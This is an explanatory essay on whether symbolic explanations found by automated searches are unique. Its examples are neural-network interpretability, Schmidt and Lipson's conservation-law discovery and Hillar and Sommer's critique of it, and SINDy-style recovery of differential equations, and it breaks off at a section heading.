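# Identifiability limits when automated systems discover symbolic explanations of neural components

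## What it means for an explanation to be the only one that fits

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights automatically until the outputs are good. The people who run the training choose the procedure, but they don't decide what the network learns. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a trained network computes. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of this research that examines the network's internal values and weights as well as its outputs.

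Researchers used to explain the parts of neural networks mostly by hand, but automated systems now do much of this work. These systems propose formulas, short programs or sentences that describe what part of a network does, test them against the network, and return the one that scores best. A high score shows that the explanation fits the tests, but a different explanation might fit them equally well. Statisticians study this problem under the name of identifiability.

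### Networks, their parts and descriptions of them

Most of the language models that researchers study are transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. A component is any part of the network that researchers explain on its own. The smallest is the neuron, a unit that holds one number per token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron whose value is large at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, but adds that real neurons often respond to several unrelated things. An attention head moves information between tokens. For example, a "previous-token head" copies information about each token to the position after it. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each token's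 numbers separately, and might supply facts about Paris where the text mentions Paris.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and the connections between them that researchers hold responsible for a given behaviour. For example, a model given the sequence A B C A B should predict C next. As Barez and colleagues recount, two heads produce this prediction in a small two-layer model. A previous-token head records at C's position that the preceding token was B. When B appears again, a later head, called the induction head, uses that record to find C.

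A symbolic explanation is a formula, logic expression or executable program meant to describe what a component or network computes. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write Python functions that take a sentence and return the attention pattern a given head should produce. Programs that attend mainly to the first token closely approximated many heads in GPT-2, a small language model.

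Symbolic regression is an older method in the same family. *AutoSR* (2026) defines it as a search for both the structure and the parameters of a mathematical expression. Given a table of times and distances for a falling object, symbolic regression could return d = 4.9t², finding both the square and the 4.9, whereas fitting a straight line would only adjust the slope and intercept. Every such search builds its explanation from a candidate library, the set of terms or operations it is allowed to use.

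Researchers often test an explanation through intervention, which means changing a network's internal values during a run and watching the output. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average. If the label "blue" is right for a neuron, setting that neuron to zero should make the model turn less often to blue things. Patching replaces a component's value with its value on another input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes patching as three runs. A clean run stores the internal values on the original prompt, a corrupt run uses a prompt that lacks the crucial information, and a final run repeats one of them with a single component's value taken from the other. For example, researchers might copy a head's output from "The capital of France is" into "The capital of Italy is" and see whether the answer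 moves from Rome towards Paris. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation or circuit reproduces what the original network does. For circuits, researchers usually measure it by ablating or patching everything outside the circuit.

### Identifiability, from parameters to explanations

*Identification in Parametric Models* (Rothenberg, 1971) develops a theory of identification for statistical models with finitely many parameters. It applies the theory to whether the coefficients in a system of simultaneous equations are identifiable, a familiar problem in economics. A set of notes on the article, titled *Rothenberg (1971)*, gives the definitions. A structure S is a set of hypotheses that implies exactly one probability distribution, F(S), for the observed data. Two structures S and S′ are observationally equivalent if F(S) = F(S′). A structure is identifiable if no other structure under consideration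 is observationally equivalent to it.

Suppose a model has the form y = (a + b)x plus noise. The pair a = 1, b = 4 and the pair a = 2, b = 3 imply the same data. Unlimited measurements would determine the sum, 5, but not a or b individually. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *Identification*, state that no one can estimate an unidentified parameter consistently, that is, with an error that vanishes as the sample grows. The sum is identifiable because every equivalent pair agrees on it. Some claims can therefore be established even when the full explanation is not unique.

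Rothenberg also distinguished global identifiability, where no other parameter value is equivalent, from local identifiability, where no other nearby value is. In y = a²x, the values a = 2 and a = −2 are equivalent, but no other value close to 2 is equivalent to 2. He proved that, under mild conditions, local identifiability holds exactly when the information matrix, which measures how much information the sample carries about the parameters, is nonsingular. The distinction matters for machine-made formulas because a search can determine a formula's constants to many decimal places even when a formula with a different form fits equally well. Narrow error bars on the constants therefore don't show that the formula is the only one that fits.

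*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) extends the term "identifiability" from parameters to explanations. It defines a mechanistic explanation as an algorithm (the "what") and its place in the network (the "where"). An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets fixed standards of validity. Two explanations conflict when they address the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A coarse account and a detailed account of the same mechanism do not conflict.

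*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) puts the idea in more general terms. Fix a distribution μ of questions about the network (what does it output here? what would it output if this neuron had the value 1?), a set of admissible explanations, and a measure D of the distance between two answers. The error of an explanation e is its average distance from the network over those questions:

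$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\right]$$

The task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest error, apart from symmetries that researchers have agreed in advance to ignore. Identifiability therefore depends on the tests and the candidate explanations as much as on the network. As long as some candidate passes every test, adding tests can only shrink the set of candidates that pass them all, and adding candidates can only enlarge it. With noisy data, near-ties matter as well as exact ties. The set of models that fit about equally well is called the Rashomon set.

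### Three kinds of multiplicity

Some competing explanations differ only in notation. Martinek (2025), in *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking*, notes that v₁/(2(1 + v₂)), v₁/(2 + 2v₂) and 0.5v₁/(v₂ + 1) are the same function. They also contain the same number of operators and operands, so preferring shorter formulas does not single one out. These differences are harmless because a reader can convert one form into another by hand, but they complicate scoring. When Martinek accepted lists of equivalent forms as correct, one program rediscovered 44.7% of the benchmark formulas, compared with 26.7% in an earlier benchmark. Part of the gain may come from his cap on formula size relative to the known answer, which also makes the search easier.

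Rival explanations pass the same tests but differ in substance. In the simplest case, they predict different outputs for inputs that nobody has tried. The functions y = x and y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) both give 0, 1 and 2 at x = 0, 1 and 2, but at x = 3 they give 3 and 9, so one measurement there would separate them. More input-output data can rule out rivals of this sort, but only if it includes inputs where their predictions differ.

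Srinivas, in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, notes that two models can agree on infinitely many predictions and still differ sharply in their gradients, the rates at which the output changes as the input changes. A reader's comment under the essay limits the concern to models that agree on nearly all inputs of interest and differ on inputs that no one cares about. That is reassuring only for some uses, because anyone who wants an explanation to predict a network's behaviour in unusual conditions does care about those inputs.

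Some explanations agree on every possible input but describe different internal steps, or the same steps in different components. No amount of input-output data can distinguish them, because they always predict the same output. Training does not directly favour one set of steps over another either. Srinivas observes that developers train models according to their outputs, and that an invertible transformation can make a network's internal features unintelligible without changing what the network does. Evidence that distinguishes these explanations therefore has to come from inside the network. The same situation arises in statistics when a model is unidentifiable only because researchers failed to record something. In the words of the notes *Partial Identification of Parametric Statistical Models*, such a model would be identifiable "if you could measure certain variables". Neural networks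 are easier to study in this respect, because researchers can record and alter any internal value.

However, what counts as "inside" depends on the component. Recording a head's attention pattern means looking inside the network, but not inside the head. The programs of Hayes and colleagues compute an attention pattern directly from a sentence's text, whereas the real head computes it from numbers it receives from earlier layers, so a program could match every pattern and still be wrong about the steps that produce them.

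### Twelve observations out of sixteen

Suppose a neuron is either on or off, depending on four yes/no features of the current word: whether it names a colour, has a capital letter, stands in quotation marks, and follows "the". These features give 2⁴ = 16 possible inputs. A Boolean function assigns "on" or "off" to each input, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 candidate functions. Each new input observed halves the number of functions consistent with the observations.

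Suppose the available texts contain 12 of the 16 combinations, but not the four in which the word is both capitalised and in quotation marks. In all 12, the neuron is on exactly when the word names a colour. The neuron's outputs for the four missing combinations are unknown, so 2⁴ = 16 functions fit the data. One is "on for colour words". Another is "on for colour words, except capitalised ones in quotation marks". A third is "on for colour words and for all capitalised words in quotation marks". All 16 score 100% on the observed inputs, and would do the same on a held-out test set from the same texts, since it would contain only those 12 combinations.

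With n binary features and m distinct inputs observed, 2^(2ⁿ − m) Boolean functions fit the observations. Ten features give 1,024 possible inputs, and observing 1,000 of them still leaves 2²⁴ functions, nearly 17 million.

Observing the four missing inputs would leave only one function. A smaller candidate library could do the same. If the search may use only one feature at a time, "on for colour words" is the only function that fits the original 12 observations. Restricting the library is reasonable when there is an independent reason for it. *AutoSR* lists several restrictions that researchers have built into symbolic regression, such as requiring that physical units match or that a curve only rise. Without an independent reason, the explanation is unique only because of the choice of library, so its uniqueness is not evidence about the neuron.

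Suppose we have all 16 observations for another neuron, which is on when exactly one of two features, a and b, is present, regardless of the other two. This function is called "exclusive or", or XOR. The observations determine the function, but it can be built in more than one way. One construction computes "a or b" and "a and b", and turns on when the first is true and the second is false. Another computes "a without b" and "b without a", and turns on when either is true.

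| a | b | a or b | a and b | a without b | b without a | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Like Martinek's fractions, these formulas are rewritings of each other, and either can be used to predict the output. They conflict once someone claims that the network computes the intermediate values. An ablation can then distinguish between them. When a and b are both 1, the output is 0. If the network contains an "a and b" unit, setting it to zero flips the output to 1. If the network uses the other construction, both intermediate units are already at zero, so zeroing them changes nothing.

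Interventions do not always single out one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network with one binary input X, two internal nodes A and B that each copy X, and an output that is on if A or B is on. If either node is ablated, the other still produces the right output, so the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all score perfectly on the usual test of faithfulness. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out {A, B}, the only complete description, and does not decide between the other two. Forcing A to 1 while X is 0 turns the output on, which {B} fails to predict, and doing the same to B rules out {A}. The right intervention is obvious in this example, but the paper describes finding interventions that separate redundant pathways in a large network as an open problem. Even in a network small enough to search thoroughly, Méloux and colleagues found conflicting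 explanations that survived swaps of internal values.

### Why one best answer hides its rivals

A search that returns only one explanation and its score does not show how many others scored the same. In the colour example, a program that tries short formulas first would stop at "on for colour words" and report 100% accuracy, whether or not the other 15 functions existed. Agreement between repeated runs is weak evidence that an explanation is unique, because the same tie-breaking rule would pick the same formula each time.

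Searches that involve some randomness, or slightly different inputs, do turn up rival explanations. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models of the Pythia family for the task of copying a token from earlier in a sequence. They varied how common the tokens were and repeated each extraction three times. The circuits differed in structure, even between repeats under the same conditions. Yet connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They conclude that the search draws from a class of interchangeable circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also starts from the premise that explanations need not be unique, but it found that its own circuits were not functionally interchangeable. A difference between two runs can therefore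 be an arbitrary choice among equivalent parts or a real difference in function. Telling which requires testing each circuit under the conditions that produced the other, because comparing the diagrams is not enough.

The program that a system returns may not be the best explanation available. Hayes and colleagues scored programs by the overlap between predicted and actual attention, where 1 is a perfect match. For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2, the best-scoring program in their collection was not the one that the system had written for that head, and switching to the best one raised the average overlap by 0.15. This is evidence of incomplete search more than of exact ties, but it still means that the program returned for a head was one candidate among many, and that its score alone could not be used to tell whether better ones existed.

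*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that when several explanations pass the tests, researchers report the whole class rather than an arbitrary member. In large networks the class may be far too big to list, but it sometimes still has a short description. For the colour neuron, researchers would report that it is on for colour words and off for others, and that nobody has yet observed its response to a capitalised word in quotation marks.

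## Conservation laws found from the motion of a pendulum

A pendulum's angle and speed change as it swings, but its energy stays the same if friction is negligible. Physicists call such a quantity conserved, and the statement that it stays the same a conservation law. Finding a conservation law in recorded data is an unusual task for symbolic regression because there is no output column to fit. Symbolic regression must find a combination of the columns that has the same value in every row, and there are infinitely many such combinations.

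*Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (Schmidt and Lipson, 2009) describes a program that searches for conservation laws in recorded motion. The researchers used motion-tracking cameras to record a pendulum, a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another), and carts between springs on an air track. The program started with random expressions made of the measured variables, constants and a few operations such as multiplication and cosine. It kept the expressions that scored best, recombined and altered them, and repeated this for a few minutes to 30 hours. For each system it returned about ten equations of different sizes, and the researchers chose the final one by hand.

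Given positions and velocities, the program returned expressions that Schmidt and Lipson identified as Hamiltonians and Lagrangians. In these systems, the Hamiltonian is the total energy, kinetic plus potential, and the Lagrangian is kinetic minus potential energy. The Lagrangian changes during the motion, but physicists can derive the equations of motion from it. Schmidt and Lipson wrote that the program found these laws "without any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry".

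### Keeping out trivial constants

Some expressions are constant or nearly constant in every data set, so they carry no information about a pendulum. The expression sin²x + cos²x always equals 1, and x₁ + 4.56 − x₂x₁/x₂ always equals 4.56 because the variables cancel. The expression 4.56 + 1/(100 + x²) varies, but only between 4.56 and 4.57.

Schmidt and Lipson (2010), in *Symbolic Regression of Implicit Equations*, described their attempts to exclude such expressions. They first rewarded expressions for equalling zero at every data point, and the search almost immediately settled on solutions like x − x. They then simplified each expression and discarded it if it reduced to zero, but the search found identities too complicated for the simplifier. Next they rewarded expressions for being non-zero away from the data, and the search returned functions such as 1/(1 + x²), which is close to zero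 over most of the data without being zero everywhere. On points taken from a circle, these direct scores never produced the right equation in 20 one-hour runs.

The score that worked compares rates of change. If f(x, y) stays constant while x and y change, the effects of the two changes on f must cancel:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\Delta x + \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\Delta y = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\Delta x}{\Delta y} = -\frac{\partial f/\partial y}{\partial f/\partial x}$$

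The score compares the ratio Δx/Δy from the recordings with the ratio of partial derivatives from the candidate formula. It is the average of −log(1 + |difference between the two|), so a perfect candidate scores 0 and all others score less. For sin²x + cos²x, both derivatives are zero, so their ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. The near-constant 4.56 + 1/(100 + x²) does not depend on y, so its predicted ratio is zero, which is wrong whenever x is changing.

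With this score, the search found the circle in all 20 runs, each in under a minute. Schmidt and Lipson had therefore used known equations to choose between scores before they used the program to search for laws.

### What passes for a single pendulum

Let θ be the pendulum's angle from its hanging position and ω its angular velocity, in units where mass, length and gravity all equal 1. The energy is H = ½ω² − cos θ. The pendulum obeys dθ/dt = ω and dω/dt = −sin θ, so good recordings will give Δθ/Δω = −ω/sin θ. The table compares this ratio with the one that each of four candidates predicts.

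| Candidate f | ∂f/∂ω | ∂f/∂θ | Predicted Δθ/Δω | Constant during the swing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H = ½ω² − cos θ | ω | sin θ | −ω/sin θ | yes |
| H² | 2Hω | 2H sin θ | −ω/sin θ | yes |
| exp(H) | exp(H) ω | exp(H) sin θ | −ω/sin θ | yes |
| L = ½ω² + cos θ | ω | −sin θ | +ω/sin θ | no |

The same thing happens for any differentiable function g. By the chain rule, both derivatives of g(H) contain the factor g′(H), which cancels in the ratio wherever it is not zero. H and exp(H) therefore get the same score, however many pendulum recordings are used.

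H and exp(H) are constant along the same curves, so they agree on which combinations of angle and speed a given swing will pass through. But they predict different rates of motion when used as a Hamiltonian, because a Hamiltonian also determines how fast things happen. Here, dθ/dt should equal ∂H/∂ω. For a pendulum released from rest at 60°, H = −0.5. Using exp(H) as the Hamiltonian gives dθ/dt = exp(−0.5)ω, or about 0.61ω, so the predicted swing runs at about 61% of the real speed. This error cannot affect the score, because dividing Δθ by Δω removes time from the comparison.

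*Supporting Online Material for Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009) reports that the program returned ω² − 19.6 cos θ for the pendulum. This is twice the energy, with gravity included as 9.8. The square or the exponential of that formula would have scored just as well, so the preference for short expressions probably determined which one the program returned.

The Lagrangian, L, is harder to rule out. Its predicted ratio has the right size but the wrong sign, so the score derived above rejects it. But Schmidt and Lipson reported negating one of the ratios, or taking the absolute value of both, to vary the type of law the search would find. With absolute values, H and L both score perfectly, even though L is not conserved. In the swing from 60°, L rises from 0.5 at release to 1.5 at the bottom, while H stays at −0.5.

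A pendulum's Hamiltonian and Lagrangian are easy to confuse. When Schmidt and Lipson removed cosine from the candidate library, the program replaced it with a shifted sine, and they list the result, ω² − 19.5999 sin(θ − 1.57079), as the same law rewritten by a trigonometric identity. But sin(θ − π/2) equals −cos θ, so the printed formula is ω² + 19.6 cos θ, which is twice the Lagrangian. This may be a misprint, but if it is not, a score based on absolute values would not have detected the wrong sign.

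### The recordings also choose the law

The law the program found also depended on the data. Given only position data, it returned the equation of the circle on which the pendulum's end moves. Given accelerations as well, it returned Newton's second law for the simpler systems. Schmidt and Lipson acknowledge that the choice of variables guides the search.

The range of motion mattered too. Given only fast, chaotic motion of the double pendulum, the search returned conservation of angular momentum, which has a simpler formula and nearly holds when the arms move so fast that gravity hardly matters. Given only slow swings, it returned approximations that hold at small angles. It found the exact energy only when given both recordings together. The first two results are rival explanations of the simplest sort, which fit the observed inputs but fail on others, just as one recorded motion can satisfy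 several different differential equations.

Schmidt and Lipson's checks gave some protection against coincidence. They tested each formula's accuracy on data withheld from the search and plotted it against the formula's size. Accuracy jumped at a certain size and improved little beyond it, and in all their experiments the formula at the jump was an exact law known from theory. They also refitted the double-pendulum formula to 100 simulated pendulums with random masses and lengths, and its coefficients varied with mass and length in a regular way. This is good evidence that the form of the equation is right for double pendulums in general, but it doesn't help in choosing between H and g(H), because both would pass all the same checks.

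### Hillar and Sommer's objection

The neuroscientist Friedrich Sommer and the mathematician Christopher Hillar disputed the claim that the program needed no physics. Hillar and Sommer (2012) report in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"* that *Science*, which had published the original paper, declined to publish their criticism as a technical comment.

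Their first point concerns the formula for the score in systems with more than two variables. There, Schmidt and Lipson allowed for the fact that x and y change together by inserting the measured ratio, r = Δx/Δy, into the candidate's derivatives. If a and b are the partial derivatives of f with respect to x and y, the adjusted versions are:

$$a' = a + \frac{b}{r}, \qquad b' = b + ra$$

Multiplying a′ by r gives b′, so the predicted ratio b′/a′ equals the measured ratio r for any function f, and every function gets a perfect score. The supplement to the original paper does this calculation for the double pendulum's energy and presents the match as confirmation, but any other function would have matched too. Hillar and Sommer also computed the published score on the original air-track data and found that it did not vary with the function, as expected from the algebra.

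A flat score cannot guide a search, so they inferred that the experiments had used a different score, which compares the plain partial derivatives with the measured ratio and allows either sign. They argued that each sign builds in some classical mechanics. With one sign, a perfect score follows from Hamilton's equations, which describe how positions and momenta change. With the other, a perfect score amounts to Newton's second law for a force that comes from a potential.

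The argument is stronger for the second sign than for the first. For a single pendulum, the first condition is ω(∂f/∂θ) + (dω/dt)(∂f/∂ω) = 0. Since ω is dθ/dt, the chain rule makes this equivalent to requiring that f not change with time, which takes no knowledge of mechanics. With the opposite sign, the condition applied to L = ½ω² + cos θ gives the pendulum's equation of motion, dω/dt = −sin θ, rather than a requirement that L be constant. It is hard to see why anyone would reward that combination of derivatives without already knowing that Lagrangians are worth finding. The cosine and the 19.6 still had to come from the data, but the scoring rule determined the kind of law.

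The rule also limits which Lagrangians the search can reach. The reduction to Newton's law works only if the kinetic energy is a sum of separate terms, one for each squared velocity. A double pendulum's kinetic energy also contains ω₁ω₂ cos(θ₁ − θ₂), because the second arm hangs from the first. Hillar and Sommer therefore conclude that this kind of score cannot find its Lagrangian. Schmidt and Lipson report Hamiltonians and Lagrangians for each system, and a caption in their supplement describes one double-pendulum equation as both. One equation cannot be both, because the two differ in the sign of the potential energy. The signs in the supplement's double-pendulum formulas match those of the Hamiltonian.

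Hillar and Sommer proposed building the physics into the score explicitly. One of their scores checks Hamilton's equations directly, including the rates of change over time, so exp(H) no longer passes and only the Hamiltonian does, up to an added constant. To use this score, the user must already know that the system has a Hamiltonian and must measure the system in suitable coordinates.

Hillar and Sommer made an earlier version of the criticism in *On the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"* (2009). That paper's entry in a bibliography of genetic programming refers to a rebuttal by Schmidt from the same year. The 2012 comment does not discuss the rebuttal.

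### Testing for laws that are not there

A search that always returns something should be tested on systems where there is nothing to find. *From Data to Laws* (Ray, 2026) introduces a benchmark of nine simulated systems, four with a conservation law and five labelled as having none. Its method trains a small neural network to output a number that varies little along each trajectory but differs between trajectories. Symbolic regression then searches for formulas, and each formula has to pass two tests.

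The first test requires the formula's standard deviation along a trajectory to be, on average, less than 1% of its mean value. This test alone is easy to pass. For a pendulum, cos θ + 1,000 would pass because it always stays within 1 of 1,000. The second test therefore requires the formula's average value to vary between trajectories by more than ten times its typical variation within one, and adding 1,000 does not help with that. A Lagrangian that swings from 0.5 to 1.5 would fail the first test, whereas H and exp(H) could pass both.

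Ray reports that the method found a law in all four systems that had one and returned none in the other five. In the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of convection, some formulas varied by only 0.046% along a trajectory but had almost the same value on every trajectory. When Ray switched off the second test, the method accepted a false law for this system. A rival method, which trains a neural network to represent a Hamiltonian, wrongly reported the square of one momentum as a conserved quantity of the double pendulum.

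However, the controls are weaker than the perfect record suggests, because four of the five systems have a conserved quantity and only Lorenz is a clean control. The benchmark's double pendulum has no friction, so its energy is constant even when its motion is chaotic. Schmidt and Lipson's program found this law in 2009, yet the benchmark counts missing it as a success. The standard restricted three-body problem also has a conserved quantity, the Jacobi integral. The other two controls are equations for a quantity spread over space, and both preserve its spatial average, although finding this would be trivial because the average is zero in every simulated run.

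The successes need the same scrutiny. In three of the four systems, parameters such as mass and stiffness differ between trajectories, but the formulas contain only the changing state. Consider a mass on a spring with position q and momentum p, starting at q = 1 and p = 0. When it passes through q = 0, its momentum has size 1 if the stiffness and mass are both 1, and size 1.5 if both are 1.5. A formula in q and p that stayed constant in both cases would need the same value at all these points. Repeating the argument for other stiffnesses and masses shows that it would need the same value everywhere. The trigonometric expression that Ray reports for this system can therefore only be an approximation.

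For two masses joined by springs, the best formula that passed the tests was a logarithm of the summed momenta. That sum is not constant, because the outer springs apply external forces to the masses, but the benchmark still counted the formula as a discovery. The method recovered the exact energy only for the Hénon–Heiles system, a model of a star's orbit, whose parameters were fixed.

Ray also chose candidate libraries to suit each system. For the Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe predator and prey populations, one library contained only x, y, ln x and ln y, the four terms of the known answer. Even so, the best combination varied by 23% and failed the first test. A more general search found a formula that passed, but its variation of 0.04% was still several hundred times that of the true law. Ray could compute the true law's variation only because he already knew the law.

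## Differential equations that share a solution

A differential equation gives the rate at which each quantity changes, so, unlike a conservation law, it predicts the whole motion from any starting point. Different equations can share a solution, and a recording of that solution fits them all equally well. The rates of change provide an output column to fit, which makes the search look easier than one for a conservation law, but they can't distinguish between equations that share the recorded solution. Mathematicians have worked out when equations share a solution for several classes of equation, and researchers can check some of these conditions before starting a search.

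### Regression on a library of terms

The best-known method is SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, which Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015) introduced in *Discovering governing equations from data*. It assumes that the equations of most physical systems contain only a few terms. One of their examples is the chaotic Lorenz system, which Ray used as a control:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z$$

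SINDy starts from a table of x, y and z at many moments, and a second table of their rates of change, which the user either measures or computes from the first. The user then chooses a candidate library, for example all products of the variables up to degree two: 1, x, y, z, x², xy, xz, y², yz and z². The program evaluates each term at every moment, which gives a third table, Θ, with ten columns. It then looks for coefficients Ξ such that

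$$\dot{X} = \Theta\,\Xi$$

where Ẋ is the table of rates. Each of the three equations has ten possible coefficients, and only 7 of the 30 should be non-zero.

With noisy data, ordinary least squares would give nearly all 30 coefficients non-zero values. SINDy therefore sets every coefficient below a cutoff to zero, refits the rest, and repeats this until the set of remaining terms stops changing. To choose the cutoff, Brunton and colleagues recommend testing on withheld data and looking for the point where extra terms barely improve accuracy, as Schmidt and Lipson did with formula size.

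Rudy, Brunton and colleagues (2016), in *Data-driven discovery of partial differential equations*, extended the method to quantities that vary over space as well as time, such as the height u of water along a canal. Each row of the table now represents one place at one moment, and the library includes derivatives in space. Here u_t is the rate of change in time, and u_x and u_xxx are the first and third derivatives in space. The program adds a penalty for each term it keeps, and the penalty grows when the library's columns are nearly redundant. It found the right terms for all seven equations in the paper's summary, although with 1% noise the coefficients of one equation were off by 70% on average.

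### One travelling wave

The Korteweg–de Vries (KdV) equation describes long waves in shallow water:

$$u_t = -6uu_x - u_{xxx}$$

One of its solutions is a soliton, a single hump that travels without changing shape:

$$u(x,t) = \frac{c}{2}\,\text{sech}^2\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{c}}{2}(x - ct - x_0)\right)$$

The hump has height c/2 and speed c, so taller solitons travel faster. Any shape that slides along at speed c also satisfies the one-way wave equation, u_t = −c·u_x, because the height at a fixed place changes only as the slope moves past. But under this equation, waves of every height travel at the same speed. The two equations therefore give different speeds for any soliton whose height differs from that of the recorded one.

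Since both equations give the correct u_t on the recording, their right-hand sides must be equal there:

$$c\,u_x = 6uu_x + u_{xxx}$$

The u_x column of the library is thus a weighted sum of two other columns. For example, when c = 1, the point on the front of the wave where u = 0.375 has a slope of −0.1875 and a u_xxx of about 0.2344. The one-way wave equation gives u_t = 0.1875, and the KdV equation gives 0.4219 − 0.2344, which is also 0.1875. Any weighted average of the two equations fits equally well, so no algorithm can use the fit to choose among these infinitely many equations.

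Rudy and colleagues point out that when both equations fit equally well, a preference for fewer terms would select the one-way wave equation, which has one term, over the KdV equation, which has two. That choice would be wrong if the recording came from shallow water.

A second soliton with a different speed breaks the tie. Suppose that u_t = αu_x + βuu_x + γu_xxx fits a soliton of speed c. Replacing u_xxx by cu_x − 6uu_x and matching the terms on both sides gives

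$$\beta = 6\gamma, \qquad \alpha = -c(1 + \gamma)$$

Any γ works for a single value of c, but the same α can satisfy the conditions for two values only if γ = −1. Then α = 0 and β = −6, which gives the KdV equation. Rudy and colleagues recovered that equation by giving their program two separate solitons of different heights.

Even so, the second soliton settles the matter only for this library. Every KdV soliton, whatever its speed, also satisfies

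$$uu_{xxx} - u_xu_{xx} + 3u^2u_x = 0$$

If the library contains these three terms, researchers can add any multiple of the left-hand side to the KdV equation without affecting the fit, however many solitons they record one at a time. To tell the resulting equations apart, they would need to record a different kind of behaviour, such as two solitons colliding.

### Checking for a tie before the search

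Scholl, Bacho and colleagues (2022) generalize this reasoning in *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations*. Let g₁, …, g_k be the quantities that the equation may use, such as u and u_x, and suppose that u_t = F(g₁, …, g_k) fits the recording. Suppose also that sums and differences of allowed functions are allowed. If an allowed function H of these quantities is zero everywhere on the recording but not zero in general, then F + H fits too. Conversely, if a different function G also fits, then F − G is such an H. The fitted equation is therefore unique exactly when no such H exists. This condition doesn't involve F or u_t, so researchers can test it before finding an equation.

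How strict the condition is depends on the class of equations.

| Allowed equations | When only one equation fits |
|---|---|
| Linear | exactly when the table of g₁, …, g_k has full rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others |
| Algebraic (polynomials, fractions, roots) | if u is itself algebraic, exactly when k is no larger than the number of independent variables and the Jacobian has rank k at some point |
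| Analytic (includes sines and exponentials) | whenever the Jacobian has rank k at some point, and sometimes otherwise |
| Any continuous function | exactly when the recorded values come arbitrarily close to every point of k-dimensional space |

The Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which the g's change as t and x change. It has rank k at a point if small movements in t and x can change each of the k quantities independently. A wave in one space dimension has only two variables, t and x, so the Jacobian can never certify an equation that uses more than two quantities.

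One solution in the paper, the wave u = sin(x + t), satisfies u_t = u_x. Neither u nor u_x is a multiple of the other, so this is the only linear equation in u and u_x that fits. But u² + u_x² = 1 everywhere, so the nonlinear equation u_t = u_x + u² + u_x² − 1 fits too. The Jacobian of u and u_x with respect to x and t has rank 1, because both quantities depend only on x + t. Another solution, u = (x + 2t)eᵗ, satisfies u_t = u + 2u_x. Here u and u_x vary independently, so no other analytic equation in those two quantities fits. Adding u_xx to the library makes the equation non-unique, because u_xx is zero everywhere on this solution and can have any coefficient.

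The usual way to check the table's rank numerically is to compute its smallest singular value, which is zero exactly when some column is redundant. Scholl and colleagues computed this value for u = exp(x − 3t), for which u and u_x are identical. It should have been zero, but errors in the estimated derivatives raised it to 10. They therefore repeated the calculation with increasingly accurate derivative formulas to see whether the value decayed exponentially towards zero, and it did.

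On the soliton, their test found no redundancy among u, u_x, u_xx and u_xxx, but it did find some once the library also contained products of two of them. Both results are correct. A user who allowed only linear equations would therefore get a valid proof that the one-way wave equation was the only candidate, even if the wave had come from the KdV equation. The rank conditions rely on the true equation being in the library, and they cannot test whether it is.

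### Thresholds for noisy recordings

Noise makes redundant columns look independent, because each column receives its own errors. Hauger, Scholl and Kutyniok (2024), in *Robust Identifiability for Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations*, worked out how much. They use the ratio ρ of the smallest singular value to the largest, so that the units of measurement don't matter. Let ε bound the total error in the table, let L and U be lower and upper bounds on the true largest singular value, and let s be the least that the smallest one could be if the columns were independent. Then

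$$\text{not unique} \;\Rightarrow\; \rho \le \frac{\varepsilon}{L - \varepsilon}, \qquad\qquad \text{unique} \;\Rightarrow\; \rho \ge \frac{s - \varepsilon}{U + \varepsilon}$$

Suppose L = U = 100 and s = 1. With ε = 0.1, the first threshold is about 0.001 and the second about 0.009, so a measured ratio of 0.02 rules out a tie and a ratio of 0.0005 rules out uniqueness. With ε = 0.8, the thresholds become about 0.008 and 0.002. Any ratio between them is compatible with both a tie and uniqueness, so the method correctly returns no conclusion.

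In simulations with linear equations, the method detected ties at noise levels up to about 10⁻⁵, provided the derivative formulas were accurate enough, and it identified unique equations correctly until the noise reached 10⁻¹. The Jacobian version detected ties only up to about 10⁻⁹ and unique equations up to 10⁻⁶, because it needs more derivatives and each differentiation amplifies noise. Few real instruments are precise enough for this version.

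Hauger and colleagues describe the classification of unique equations as the more robust of the two, but a method that called every equation unique would also score perfectly on unique equations. The failures that matter are non-unique equations classified as unique, and these appear first. The thresholds also depend on constants that users rarely know. In the experiments, the researchers estimated several of these constants, including s, from the noisy data, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't fully apply to the results.

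### Why chaotic recordings are informative

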